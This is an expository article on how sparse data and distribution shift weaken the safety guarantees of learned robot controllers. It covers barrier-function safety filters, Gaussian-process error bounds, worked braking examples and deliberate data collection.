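# Data sparsity and distribution shift in learned robot control with safety guarantees

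## Learned controllers and what their safety guarantees assume

A learned robot controller is a control rule fitted, wholly or in part, to data. The controller, called a "policy" in reinforcement learning, turns the robot's measured state into motor commands many times a second. Learning helps when nobody can fully describe the robot's behaviour in advance, for example because the weight of the next parcel or the grip of wet grass is unknown. It also makes safety harder to prove. A safety guarantee is a proved statement that the robot will respect stated limits, always or with a stated probability, provided that stated assumptions hold. When part of the controller comes from data, some of those assumptions concern the data.

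Data sparsity and distribution shift commonly undermine the safety guarantees of learned controllers. Data are sparse when there are few or none for some of the states and commands that the robot may reach. Distribution shift means that the conditions in use differ from those that produced the training data. Controller-induced shift occurs because a robot runs in closed loop. Each command changes the state that the controller meets next, so a new controller takes the robot to new states. Environmental shift comes from a change in the robot or its surroundings, such as a new payload or a wet floor. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction for controllers that copy an expert's demonstrations. The copy's own errors shift the distribution, but disturbances and errors in the model of the robot would shift it even if the copy were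 perfect.

### The robot, its dynamics and its limits

A wheeled robot shows the pieces. McKinnon and Schoellig (2018), in *Learn Fast, Forget Slow*, drove a 900 kg ground vehicle repeatedly along the same paths, about 3 km in all, with a stereo camera to tell it where it was. The simplest useful state x for such a vehicle holds two position coordinates and a heading. The command u holds a forward speed and a turn rate. The dynamics are the rule by which the current state and command produce the next state x':

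x' = f(x, u, w)

Here w stands for whatever the model does not predict, such as wheel slip or a stone under one tyre. If the vehicle points east, the command is 1 m/s straight ahead, and w is zero, then the vehicle is 10 cm further east after a tenth of a second. The controller is a function u = π(x). A limit takes the form c(x, u, w) ≤ 0. For a vehicle that must stay within one metre of its path, c is the distance from the path minus one metre.

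Engineers usually know something about a robot's dynamics before they collect any data. In their survey *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write the dynamics as the sum of a known part, which reflects this prior knowledge, and an unknown part, which the robot learns from data. For the 900 kg vehicle, the known part includes the geometry used to calculate the next position from the actual speed and turn rate. McKinnon and Schoellig did not fully know how the actual speed and turn rate follow the commanded ones. So at each step they subtracted the known model's prediction from the measured outcome and divided by the length of the step. The result is one training example for the unknown part. Payload, terrain and tyre pressure all affect this result, and the method assumes that the vehicle cannot measure any of them directly.

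A learned correction can keep a robot within a limit it would otherwise break. Brunke and colleagues simulated a quadrotor whose planner used a model with 1.5 times the true mass and inertia. With that model alone, the quadrotor soon crossed its position limit. With a learned correction tuned on 800 samples (80 seconds of data), it stayed within the limit, by a margin that grew with the correction's uncertainty.

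### Three levels of safety

"Safe" covers promises of very different strength, and the survey sorts them into three levels.

| Level | What must hold | Methods that usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| I: constraints encouraged | c ≤ ε, with a penalty on the excess ε; or an expected total violation cost below a budget d | Reinforcement learning with penalties or cost budgets, usually without a prior model of the robot |
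| II: constraints met with probability p | Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p | Learned dynamics inside robust or predictive control, and safety filters, when the error bound is probabilistic |
| III: constraints always met | c ≤ 0 at every step | The same control methods and filters, when the error bound holds without exception |

Level I gives no guarantee about any single run. A controller can crash occasionally and still meet a limit on average cost if its other runs are clean. These methods need little prior knowledge but a lot of data. In the survey's tests of balancing a pole on a cart, each reinforcement-learning variant used more than nine hours of simulated time. The variants that took account of the constraint ended up violating it far less than the standard algorithm, which is useful but does not guarantee safety. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues,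 October 2026) still attributes no guarantee of its own to model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without a model of the robot.

At Level II, the probability p may apply to only one constraint at one time step. If a robot stays within its limit with 99% probability at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. A joint constraint avoids this by covering the whole planning horizon, but it tends to make the robot very cautious, so McKinnon and Schoellig enforced their constraints individually. A figure such as "99% safe" is therefore ambiguous unless it is given with the constraints and time steps it covers.

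Whether a method that learns the dynamics reaches Level II or Level III usually depends on its bound on the error of the learned part. The data affect the guarantee through that bound.

### From measurements to a safe command

Some assumption has to connect the states the robot has visited with the states it has not. The bluntest is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit L on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes:

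‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

Suppose the vehicle drifts sideways at 0.05 m/s when it drives at 1 m/s, and we assume that the drift as a function of speed has a Lipschitz constant L of 0.1. Then the drift at 1.5 m/s would be at most 0.10 m/s, although nobody has measured it there. If the true L is 0.3, the drift could reach 0.20 m/s, twice the calculated bound, even though the measurement at 1 m/s was correct.

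A Gaussian process is subtler. It is a probabilistic model that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation grows away from the data. Write z for a new pair of state and command, y for the remainders already measured, K for the matrix of similarities among the old data points, k for the similarities between z and those points, κ(z, z) for the variance assumed before any data, and σ² for the variance of the noise. Then

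mean: μ(z) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

standard deviation: s(z) = √( κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k )

The mean is a weighted sum of past remainders, with the most weight on points similar to z. Far from all data, the similarities vanish. The mean then falls back to zero, which leaves only the known model, and the standard deviation returns to its starting value, both of which are desirable where data are sparse.

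The second formula does not contain y, so once the designer has fixed the similarity function, the standard deviation s depends on where the robot took its measurements and not on what it measured. If the vehicle has driven a stretch of road many times in the dry and the road is now icy, s stays small. A Gaussian process can therefore indicate that a state is new, but it does not by itself indicate that the dynamics in a familiar state have changed. A guarantee also needs a multiplier that turns s into a bound on the error, and that multiplier depends on how smooth the true function is.

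With an error bound in hand, the next task is to say which states are safe, and this takes more than checking the limits. A heavy vehicle half a metre short of a wall and moving at full speed has broken no limit yet, but it will, whatever the brakes do. The safe set is a set of states from which the robot can be kept within its limits for all later time. A control barrier function b describes such a set with a single number: b(x) is non-negative on the safe set, and the command must satisfy

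b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α b(x), with α between 0 and 1

The general definition allows a curved function of b in place of α b. For a slow robot near a wall, b could be the distance to the wall minus one metre. At three metres, b is 2. With α = 0.1, the next value must be at least 1.8, so the robot can move at most 20 cm closer in this step, and this limit shrinks as it approaches the wall. For a fast, heavy robot, the state must also include speed, and b must subtract the braking distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a. At 2 m/s, that distance is 1 m if the tyres can provide a deceleration of 2 m/s², and 2 m if wet ground halves the deceleration. On wet ground, a barrier function built for dry ground therefore certifies states from which the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

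A safety filter puts the barrier function to work. Some other controller, perhaps a neural network with no guarantee at all, proposes a command v, and the filter changes it as little as possible:

choose u to minimise ‖u − v‖², subject to b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α b(x)

If v already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments (2021)* simulates a small example with the wheeled-robot model above. The original command steers straight for a destination and ignores obstacles and w. The filtered command also keeps the robot from crossing a line in front of each obstacle at the next step. Once the filter used a learned bound on w, the robot took a more roundabout path and kept clear of the obstacles.

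Since f is partly learned, the condition has to hold for every next state that the error bound allows. Brunke and colleagues warn that otherwise an error in the learned part can lead the filter to approve unsafe commands. Two kinds of filter that do not use a hand-made barrier function also need a model and a bound on its error. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set in advance on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A predictive safety filter searches at each step for a backup trajectory that ends in a small region already known to be safe.

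### What the guarantees take for granted

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats this dependence on the model as the fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. Generous error bounds shrink the safe set and leave the robot little room to learn or even to work, while tight bounds may fail to cover the robot's actual behavior, in which case the theorem no longer applies. In the experiment, a small quadrotor learned to fly up and down near the floor under a filter that allowed any action inside the safe set and took over at the edge. The researchers then switched on a fan, a kind of disturbance the quadrotor had never met, and even a safety controller designed for the worst case within its bounds could let it hit the ground. The quadrotor stayed clear of the ground when the system also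 checked its predictions against incoming measurements and retreated once the two disagreed.

The assumptions differ in detail from proof to proof, but five recur:

- The noise w stays within a known bound, or it follows a known distribution, very often as independent Gaussian draws. The first version supports "always" and the second "with probability p".
- The unknown part of the dynamics is smooth, and the designer has a number for how smooth. Brunke and colleagues give a known Lipschitz constant as an example of an assumption that is difficult to verify before the robot runs.
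- The data represent the states and commands that the robot will meet. Gahlawat and colleagues put it strictly: the properties of a learned system hold only for the distributions that its training data support.
- The dynamics in use are the dynamics that produced the data. A vehicle with one model for all conditions, as McKinnon and Schoellig observe, must relearn from scratch when snow or rain changes the ground, or else drive on a model that is wrong.
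- The controller receives the true state, perhaps with some noise. Most of the methods in the 2021 survey assume this and set aside the problem of estimating the state from, say, camera images.

Some of these assumptions are much easier to defend than others. A manufacturer can often bound sensor noise on a test bench, but inspecting a dataset cannot establish that it represents the conditions a robot will face next winter.

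*SAFTER (2026)*, a safety filter tested on a four-legged robot with a laser scanner, shows how narrow a safety proof can be. The theorem applies to a simplified model of the robot in continuous time, whereas the filter recomputes its answer ten times a second and checks its backup trajectory only at selected instants. The filter uses the obstacles in the current scan and holds them fixed during each computation. The proof does not cover hidden surfaces, moving obstacles missing from the model, arbitrary scanner noise or the body's failure to follow its commands exactly, so the evidence for safety in those cases has to come from experiments.

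### The open problem in 2021 and in 2026

Brunke and colleagues ended their survey with four open challenges, the third of which is scale and efficiency. They noted that many of the methods had run only on small toy problems, and that in practice researchers also face sparse data, distribution shift and a trade-off between solution quality and computation time. Efficient learning, they wrote, depends on designing the control architecture, collecting training data systematically and choosing a suitable function class (the set of functions from which learning may choose, such as linear models, Gaussian processes or neural networks). For these they cited, respectively, Mueller, Schoellig and D'Andrea (2012) on learning corrections over repeated runs, Dean and colleagues (2018) on learning safely to control a constrained linear system, and McKinnon and Schoellig (2019) on probabilistic models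 for unknown environments.

The long survey gives this only two sentences, and their placement understates its importance. It lists verifying the assumptions behind the guarantees, with as little data as possible, as a separate, fourth challenge. But sparse data and shifting conditions are the most common ways for two of those assumptions, representative data and unchanged dynamics, to fail. A shortage of data in the wrong place can therefore not only lengthen training but also leave a robot with a safety certificate that does not apply to it.

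The October 2026 tutorial reviews ten years of sessions on learning-based control at a leading control conference, with 182 papers. Schoellig is an author of both works, so some overlap in opinion is likely, but the tutorial's list of remaining problems is still informative. Schoellig and colleagues want systems that keep learning as their dynamics, surroundings and tasks change, without forgetting what they learned before, exceeding real-time limits on computing and memory, or losing their guarantees. They want robots that seek out the parts of their behaviour they model poorly, and uncertainty estimates that stay reliable through continual updates. They would extend the methods to dynamics that vary over time or switch abruptly, and connect perception and state estimation more closely to control. They also ask for benchmarks that compare methods by the data and prior knowledge they need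 and by how well they generalise, as well as by task performance.

According to the tutorial, performance on robots in the field depends strongly on the coverage and quality of the training data. Training under randomly varied conditions can make up for part of the mismatch between training and the field, but it reduces performance by an amount that is hard to predict. *Beyond Terminal Constraints (2026)*, published a month later, still describes safety for general high-dimensional nonlinear systems as an open problem.

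Researchers address these gaps in five ways, which they often combine. Deliberate data collection sends the robot, within safe limits, to the states where new measurements would be most informative. Restricting the model to a narrower class of functions lets a few measurements determine it, provided that the true dynamics fit the class. Staying close to the training data keeps the controller where the data support its error bounds. Recalibration updates those bounds as the controller changes, often through conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to compute an error bound that holds with a stated probability. The fifth approach is to train on very broad data, much of it simulated, with the aim that few conditions will be unfamiliar. Engineers then judge the controller by trial.

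## How sparse and shifting data break a guarantee

The simplest error bound for a learned model takes two lines to derive. Suppose that h(v) is an unknown quantity that depends on speed v, and that yᵢ is a measurement of it at speed vᵢ. If the noise is at most E and h has the Lipschitz constant L, then

|yᵢ − h(vᵢ)| ≤ E and |h(v) − h(vᵢ)| ≤ L |v − vᵢ|

Together these limit h at speeds that nobody has tried:

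|h(v) − yᵢ| ≤ L |v − vᵢ| + E

Each measurement gives a range for h(v), with an uncertainty of E at the measured speed that grows steadily with distance from it. The true value lies in every range, so the final bound is their overlap. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) bounds unknown dynamics this way. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits the extension between data points to McShane (1934) and the treatment of bounded noise to Milanese and Novara (2004).

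### A certificate for stopping

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 3 m/s. Its brakes nominally slow it by 3 m/s², minus an unknown loss that depends on speed. Let L be 0.5 per second and E be 0.1 m/s². Measurements at 0 and 1 m/s both showed zero loss. At 3 m/s the nearest measurement is 2 m/s away, so the loss could be as large as 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.1 m/s². A cautious certificate uses this worst value for the whole stop, which leaves 1.9 m/s² of braking and gives a stopping distance of 3²/(2 × 1.9) = 2.37 m.

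If one more measurement, at 2.5 m/s, also shows zero loss, the least certain speed changes from 3 m/s to 1.75 m/s, halfway between two measurements. The loss there could be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475 m/s², and the certified distance drops to 1.78 m. If the loss on the dry floor is in fact zero, the robot stops in 1.5 m, so both certificates are correct and the second is more useful.

Then somebody mops the floor. Water takes away 1.2 m/s² of braking at every speed, and the true stopping distance becomes 2.5 m.

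| Dry-floor measurements, all zero | Worst-case loss | Certified distance | Shortfall on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 and 1 m/s | 1.1 m/s² | 2.37 m | 0.13 m |
| At 0, 1 and 2.5 m/s | 0.475 m/s² | 1.78 m | 0.72 m |
| At every speed | 0.1 m/s² | 1.55 m | 0.95 m |

More dry-floor data tighten the certificate, so the robot exceeds it by more when the floor is wet. With a milder film of water that reduces braking deceleration by only 1.0 m/s², the robot would need 2.25 m to stop. The certificate from two measurements would still hold, by luck, but the one from three would not. The extra margin included because data are sparse can cover an unplanned change, but good data remove that margin.

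The wet floor violates the assumption that the old measurements still apply. The smoothness assumption still holds, because the loss is 1.2 m/s² at every speed, so L = 0.5 is still a valid limit on how fast the loss changes with speed. One new measurement at 2.5 m/s would be enough to detect the problem. It would show a loss of about 1.2 m/s² where the dry test gave zero, a difference far too large to come from noise of 0.1 in each reading. But the robot gets that measurement only by braking on the wet floor, and by then it may have less than 2.5 m left.

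### How much data a space takes

Speed is a single variable, so three measurements covered it fairly well. Measuring at ten values of one variable takes ten measurements, and measuring every combination of ten values for two variables takes a hundred. A quadrotor's state commonly has twelve variables: three for position, three for orientation, and the rates of change of all six. Ten values of each make 10¹² combinations, not counting the commands. At a hundred measurements a second, measuring them all would take about 317 years of flying.

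Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the same effect in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*. A learner has to find a hidden rectangle by probing points, and each probe reveals only whether the point lies inside. If the probes form an n × n grid, each edge of the learned rectangle is off by at most one grid cell, so the error shrinks like 1/n. But the grid takes N = n² probes, so the error shrinks only like 1/√N as probes are added. In d dimensions the rate is N^(−1/d), so halving the grid spacing takes twice the data in one dimension and 4,096 times the data in twelve.

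Even with the same spacing, a grid covers a space less closely as the number of dimensions d grows. The point farthest from the grid is in the middle of a cell, and its distance from the nearest grid point grows with √d. With a spacing of 0.1, that distance is 0.05 in one dimension and 0.17 in twelve, and the Lipschitz bound grows with it. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a more general result, that (2D/ε)^d points are enough to come within ε of every point in a set of diameter D. Its error bound has a statistical part, which shrinks like 1/√N, and a geometric part, which is L times the spacing. The geometric part is the one that gets worse in high dimensions.

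These counts describe the worst case, and robots usually need less data in practice. A robot's dynamics rarely depend on where in the room it stands, which removes some variables, and most tasks use only a small part of the state space. Schoellig and colleagues tuned a single parameter of a pole-balancing controller and came close to the best value after five trials of 30 seconds each. In one respect, though, 317 years is an underestimate. Sun and colleagues point out that a robot's measurements follow one another along a path, so consecutive ones are strongly correlated. A hundred readings from one second of smooth flight all describe nearly the same state.

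The rectangle example also shows that denser sampling cannot make up for sampling too small a region. If the hidden rectangle extends beyond the square the learner probes, even an infinitely fine grid recovers only the part inside the square.

### What the data leave open

Huang and colleagues prove a result about that outside region. They consider how to check a fixed sequence of commands, such as a short burst of motion from a learned controller, before the robot executes it. Given a model and a few measurements of single steps on the real robot, the check computes a tube, meaning a set of states for each time step that should contain the robot's state. The sequence passes if the tube misses every obstacle.

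Suppose the plan passes through a region without measurements. For any model that fits the data, adding a smooth bump of height a to its predictions only inside that region describes one possible robot, and subtracting the bump describes another. Both robots would have produced exactly the recorded data, but their states differ by 2a once the plan crosses the region. A tube that contains both states needs a half-width of at least a in the direction of the bump. Without assumptions about the model error between measurements, a can be arbitrarily large. A method that is correct for every robot consistent with the data must then either return an infinitely wide tube or not approve the plan.

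Brunke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure of the problem. The bump argument proves one version of this claim. Limits on the size and steepness of the model error keep the necessary width finite but not zero, and the dynamics can make a small difference grow over the rest of the plan.

In simulation, Huang and colleagues compared their method, ForeReach, with a simpler method that fits one error bound to all the measurements and uses it everywhere. They used a six-state vehicle model and measurements from a corridor. For plans that left the corridor, the simpler method's tubes contained the true path 42.2% of the time with 25 measurements and 4.5% of the time with 400. The extra data came from inside the corridor, so they narrowed the tube without adding evidence about the region outside. The mopped floor had the same effect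 on the braking certificate, but there the dynamics changed, whereas here they stayed the same and the plan left the corridor.

With 400 measurements, ForeReach approved none of the plans that left the corridor. It approved 98.3% of the safe plans that stayed inside, up from 49.0% with 25 measurements. When the commands came from a learned controller, it declined 5.1% of the quarter of plans nearest to the data and 95.9% of the quarter farthest away. Its guarantee depends on a Lipschitz constant that comes from outside the data, and measurements can refute that constant but cannot confirm it.

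### A filter with no command left

Declining to approve a plan is harmless while the robot is parked, but a safety filter works on a moving robot and has to issue a command at every step.

Suppose the braking robot is 2 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s. With measurements at 0 and 1 m/s only, the certified stopping distance is 2.37 m, so the filter cannot certify any command, not even full braking, which would stop the robot in 1.5 m on the dry floor. Engineers call such a filter infeasible. Adding the third measurement cuts the certified distance to 1.78 m and makes the filter feasible again.

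Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, worked out exactly when this happens for one common design. Their filter uses a control barrier function and a Gaussian process, for a robot whose commands enter the dynamics linearly. At each state it needs a command u with

‖Qu + r‖ ≤ gu + p

On the right, p is the predicted safety margin if the robot applies no command, and g is the predicted gain in margin per unit of command. The left side is the standard deviation of the predicted margin, multiplied by β. The term r is present even without a command, and the term Qu grows with the command because the data also leave the command's effect uncertain.

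The difficulty arises even with a single command, u, for braking. Suppose p = −1, so that doing nothing is unsafe, and each unit of braking adds g = 1 to the predicted margin. Leaving out r, if each unit also adds 0.5 to the uncertainty, the condition is 0.5u ≤ u − 1, and any u of at least 2 meets it. If each unit adds 1.2 instead, the uncertainty grows faster than the predicted margin, so no amount of braking meets the condition 1.2u ≤ u − 1.

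For several commands, let F = QᵀQ − gᵀg, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of F. If λ is negative, there is a direction of command in which the predicted benefit outgrows the uncertainty, and the filter is feasible. If λ is positive, the filter is feasible exactly when both of these hold:

[p g] C⁻¹ [p g]ᵀ ≥ β²

p − gF⁻¹(Qᵀr − gᵀp) ≥ 0

Here C is the covariance matrix that the Gaussian process gives for the no-command term and the command effects. The first inequality, which compares the size of the predictions with their uncertainty, is necessary in every case. The borderline case λ = 0 has a similar extra inequality. The test is practical because a computer can check λ before it solves for the command. But the proof for negative λ relies on the command being able to grow as large as necessary, and real brakes have a maximum.

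The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car that follows another at a safe distance. The car weighed 3,300 kg, twice the 1,650 kg used in the model. With a filter that relied only on the model, the car broke the distance limit after about seven seconds. With the Gaussian process, the filter always became infeasible before the car became unsafe. The researchers then stopped the run, added its data and started again. The feasible region grew from run to run, and after seven runs and 189 data points the car completed the task. But the data for the first Gaussian process came from the run that broke the limit, which did no harm only because the car was simulated.

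When data are sparse, the measurements that would make a safety filter feasible may require commands that the filter cannot yet certify. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi et al., 2022) notes that a dataset covering every direction of command could be unsafe to collect. It requires only that, while the car ahead is still far away, the uncertainty is low in at least one safe direction, such as braking. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner et al., 2025) observes that most methods assume the uncertainty is small enough, and that most work on the problem assumes a safe backup controller. Using a backup controller is sensible if one exists, but the guarantee in the hardest moments then comes from the backup rather than the learned part.

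### What changes when the distribution shifts

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) notes that limited data add to the problem of distribution shift because a finite sample describes even the training distribution only roughly. How a shift affects a guarantee depends on whether the dynamics have changed.

Old measurements remain true in a controller-induced shift, such as when a new controller drives a robot at 3 m/s after it has only ever driven at up to 1 m/s. A bound that widens with distance from the data, like the Lipschitz bound above, remains valid but becomes less useful. The guarantee fails when the bound does not widen, for instance because the designer computed a single error margin from runs of the old controller.

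*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an extreme example. The state is a single number x that must not fall below zero. The model predicts that a positive command u raises x, but x actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers it. The old controller always applies u = −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. From these runs the designer computes a margin of about 1.34, which covers the model's error in 90% of them, and uses it to build a barrier-function filter. The new filter starts each run with a positive command between about 0.8 and 1.3, which drives x below zero every time. The model's error now starts above 2.5, so the margin holds in none of the new runs.

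The example is contrived in that few models get the sign of a command wrong, but the circularity behind it is general. The margin determines the controller, the controller determines which states the robot visits, and the model's error in those states determines how large the margin should have been.

In an environmental shift the dynamics do change, for example through wear, as Sun and colleagues note. Old measurements can then become false, in which case being close to the data gives no protection, as in the earlier example of the icy road.

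Transfer from a simulator to a real robot can change both the dynamics and the controller. The real motors and floor differ from the simulated ones, so the robot responds differently to the same commands and reaches states that seldom or never occurred in training. If engineers then adjust the controller on the real robot, the robot will reach different states again. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, consider errors in the dynamics model perhaps the most significant source of distribution shift, and add that random disturbances can worsen their effect. They also list a change in the robot's starting states, which can happen even if the controller and the dynamics stay the same, for example when somebody puts the robot down in a new place.

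Combining new measurements with old ones works after a controller-induced shift, but after an environmental shift it can be worse than discarding the old ones. This is because any method that averages will give a hundred dry-floor measurements more weight than one from the wet floor.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A controller that imitates an expert drifts into unfamiliar states as small errors add up. Optimising a controller against a learned model also leads it into unfamiliar states, because the optimiser favours actions that the model wrongly predicts will work well.

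Suppose an optimiser must choose among ten equally good commands. The model predicts a value for each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The optimiser takes the command with the highest prediction, which here is the one with the most positive error. On average, that prediction is about 1.5 too high, even though the model is unbiased across all commands. With a thousand commands, it is about 3.2 too high.

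Sparse data make this worse because errors are usually larger far from the measurements. Suppose nine of the ten commands lie near the data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the tenth lies far away and has a standard deviation of 1. The optimiser picks the tenth command about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice, and the prediction is then 0.9 too high on average. In the braking example, a planner that minimises travel time would favour speeds at which the model overestimates braking strength, because the model predicts that the robot can brake later at those speeds.

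*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) calls the result model exploitation: far from the training data, the model's mispredictions lead the controller to poor or even catastrophic commands. Controller-induced shift is more dangerous than the word "shift" suggests, because the new states include a disproportionate share of those where the model is wrong in the direction that the objective rewards. A low average error on held-out data is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the optimiser's commands are distributed differently from those in the test set.

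Designers can forbid the unfamiliar region or penalise uncertain predictions there. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) does the first by defining a trusted domain, in which the gap between the model and the true dynamics stays below a set limit. Staying near the data is a simple condition to state, but, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the model is accurate. To penalise uncertainty, designers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each prediction. With a multiple of 2, the optimiser in the ten-command example picks the distant command less than 3% of the time. Inside a safety filter, however, the same subtraction can leave a moving robot with no command it can certify.

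## The case for collecting data deliberately

When a safety filter cannot certify any command, it lacks measurements at particular states and commands, and data from elsewhere will not help. Researchers who favour deliberate collection argue that the robot should visit those states and try those commands on purpose, while staying within its safety limits. Logs of normal operation are a poor substitute because a controller that works well keeps the robot in a narrow band of states and repeats much the same commands.

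### Where a guarantee needs data

Consider a robot that follows a moving reference. Let e be its distance from the reference, K the feedback gain and m the part of the dynamics that the model gets wrong. In the simplest case,

rate of change of e = −K e + m

If the model error |m| is at most 0.3 m/s and the feedback gain K is 15 per second, feedback outweighs the model error whenever the tracking error |e| exceeds 0.3/15 = 0.02 m, so the robot ends up within 2 cm of the reference. The model can be poor far from the reference, where feedback is strong, but feedback weakens as the robot gets closer, so the remaining error depends on the model's accuracy there.

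Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2020), in *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control*, turned this reasoning into a measure of a dataset, which they call the ρ-gap. It compares how near the closest measurements are with how near they need to be. Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Data on the Stability of Learning-Based Control*, then extended it to a wider class of robots. For a single unknown function, their later definition amounts to

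ρ(x) = max{0, φ(x)² − r(x)² + ν}, with r(x)² = −ln(1 − q(x)²)

φ(x) is the distance from x to the M-th nearest measurement, in units of the distance over which the Gaussian process treats two points as similar. The required distance r(x) depends on q(x), the largest uncertainty the stability proof allows at x, as a fraction of the uncertainty before any data. The allowance ν covers measurement noise and shrinks as M grows. If the proof allows half the original uncertainty, r is 0.54, and if it allows only a tenth, r is 0.10. As q approaches 1, r grows without limit, because the robot needs no data where prior knowledge suffices. If ρ is zero everywhere, the controller is stable with the stated probability. Wherever ρ is positive, the data are too sparse for the proof, so a map of ρ shows an engineer where to measure next.

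The commands in the data matter as well as the states. In the first paper's simulation, a controller followed a repeating path with a model learned from 1,000 samples. The guaranteed error was largest where the ρ-gap peaked. The robot had passed through that stretch many times, but always with large commands, so the learner could not separate the robot's own motion from the effect of the command. Separating them takes small commands, which reveal the robot's own motion, as well as large ones, which reveal the command's effect. The braking robot, for example, could coast to measure the drag and stop hard to measure the brakes.

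A small, well-chosen dataset can give more accurate tracking than a larger one. In the later paper, Lederer and colleagues recorded 100 samples and let the controller use only ten at a time, with a new ten for each tenth of the path. Over 100 random reference paths, choosing the ten with the largest ρ-gaps gave about a seventh of the mean squared tracking error of using all 100. Choosing ten by an information measure along the path gave about a third, so much of the gain came from choosing samples near the path. They point out that new data in one region can loosen the error bound in another, because the fitted function may become steeper. This explains how more data can weaken a guarantee, but not fully why the actual error rose. The evidence comes from a single simulated system with two state variables.

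In *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023) proved that the guaranteed tracking error shrinks like 1/√(data density), with density measured where data along the reference trajectory are sparsest. Quadrupling that density halves the guaranteed error. The robot can run the task, add the new measurements to the model and repeat until the guaranteed error is small enough. Random sampling over the whole state space is far less efficient. With two state variables, halving the prediction error takes 64 times as much data at the rate Lederer and colleagues derive, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The method assumes that the unknown function is a plausible draw from the chosen Gaussian process and that the feedback gain is high enough.

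### Excite, estimate, bound, control

A robot can collect data safely only if its controller allows for the disturbance that the collection causes. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, treat a robot with linear dynamics:

x′ = A x + B u + w

The matrices A and B are unknown, but the designer starts with rough estimates of them and a bound on the estimates' errors. Each entry of the disturbance w stays within ±σ_w, and the states and commands must satisfy linear constraints at every step. The aim is to keep a quadratic cost on the states and commands low.

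The first step is to excite the system. The command is u = Kx + η, where the feedback Kx keeps the robot within its limits and η is a small random signal that makes the data informative. Without η, the command would always be the same function of the state, and the data might not show which of the two had caused a given motion. Ordinary practice uses Gaussian noise, which occasionally takes very large values. Dean and colleagues keep every entry of η within ±σ_η and design K as if the disturbance were larger by the most that η could add. (Researchers who train a controller to copy an expert sometimes add noise to the demonstrations for a related reason.)

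The second step estimates A and B by least squares: the estimates are the matrices that best predict each measured state from the previous state and command. The third step bounds their error. With probability at least 1 − δ, and after a long enough run,

error in A and B ≤ constant × (σ_w C/σ_η) × √((n + d)/T) × a logarithmic factor

for n state variables, d command variables and T time steps. C measures how strongly the feedback turns disturbances into commands. Four times the data halves the error, and so does twice the excitation. But more excitation also uses up more of the room within the limits, so the designer cannot simply turn it up. Since the bound contains properties of the true system, it describes how fast learning goes and does not give an engineer a number to use. For that, the researchers recommend statistical resampling of the data.

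The last step designs a controller that is safe for every system within the error bound. Choosing K directly is awkward because the state after many steps depends on high powers of A + BK. The researchers instead use system level synthesis. They choose how far the state and command should move at each step after a disturbance, which turns the limits into constraints that a computer can handle efficiently, and then recover K from these responses.

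Model error enters this design as an extra disturbance. Suppose that a disturbance of size 1 moves the robot, and that the wrong model turns this motion into a further disturbance of at most τ. That one causes another of at most τ², and so on. If τ is below 1, the extra disturbances add up to at most

τ + τ² + τ³ + … = τ/(1 − τ)

The designer leaves room for this sum inside every limit. The allowance is a quarter of the original disturbance when τ = 0.2, equal to it when τ = 0.5, and nine times as large when τ = 0.9. Any controller that passes the test keeps the true system stable and within its limits for all time, for any disturbances within their bound. After learning, this guarantee holds with the same probability as the error bound, and that probability covers the whole run, not each step separately.

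The simulated test system had two state variables, limited to ±8, and one command, limited to ±4. Model errors started at 0.1 and fell as the robot explored within its limits. The conditions for proving that the final controller performs well could not be met at errors of 0.05 or more. At 0.03 or less, the guaranteed controller was close to the best possible. By the square-root rule, going from 0.05 to 0.03 takes about 2.8 times the data, so a modest amount of extra data can determine whether there is a performance guarantee at all.

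### Improving the controller during the run

In this scheme the robot explores first and gets its better controller only at the end. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) instead updates the controller during a single uninterrupted run. Two controllers that are each safe when used from the start can still break a limit when the robot switches between them, because the state at the switch reflects the old controller's commands. Li and colleagues therefore let the controller change only slightly at each step and tighten the limits to allow for the effect of these changes.

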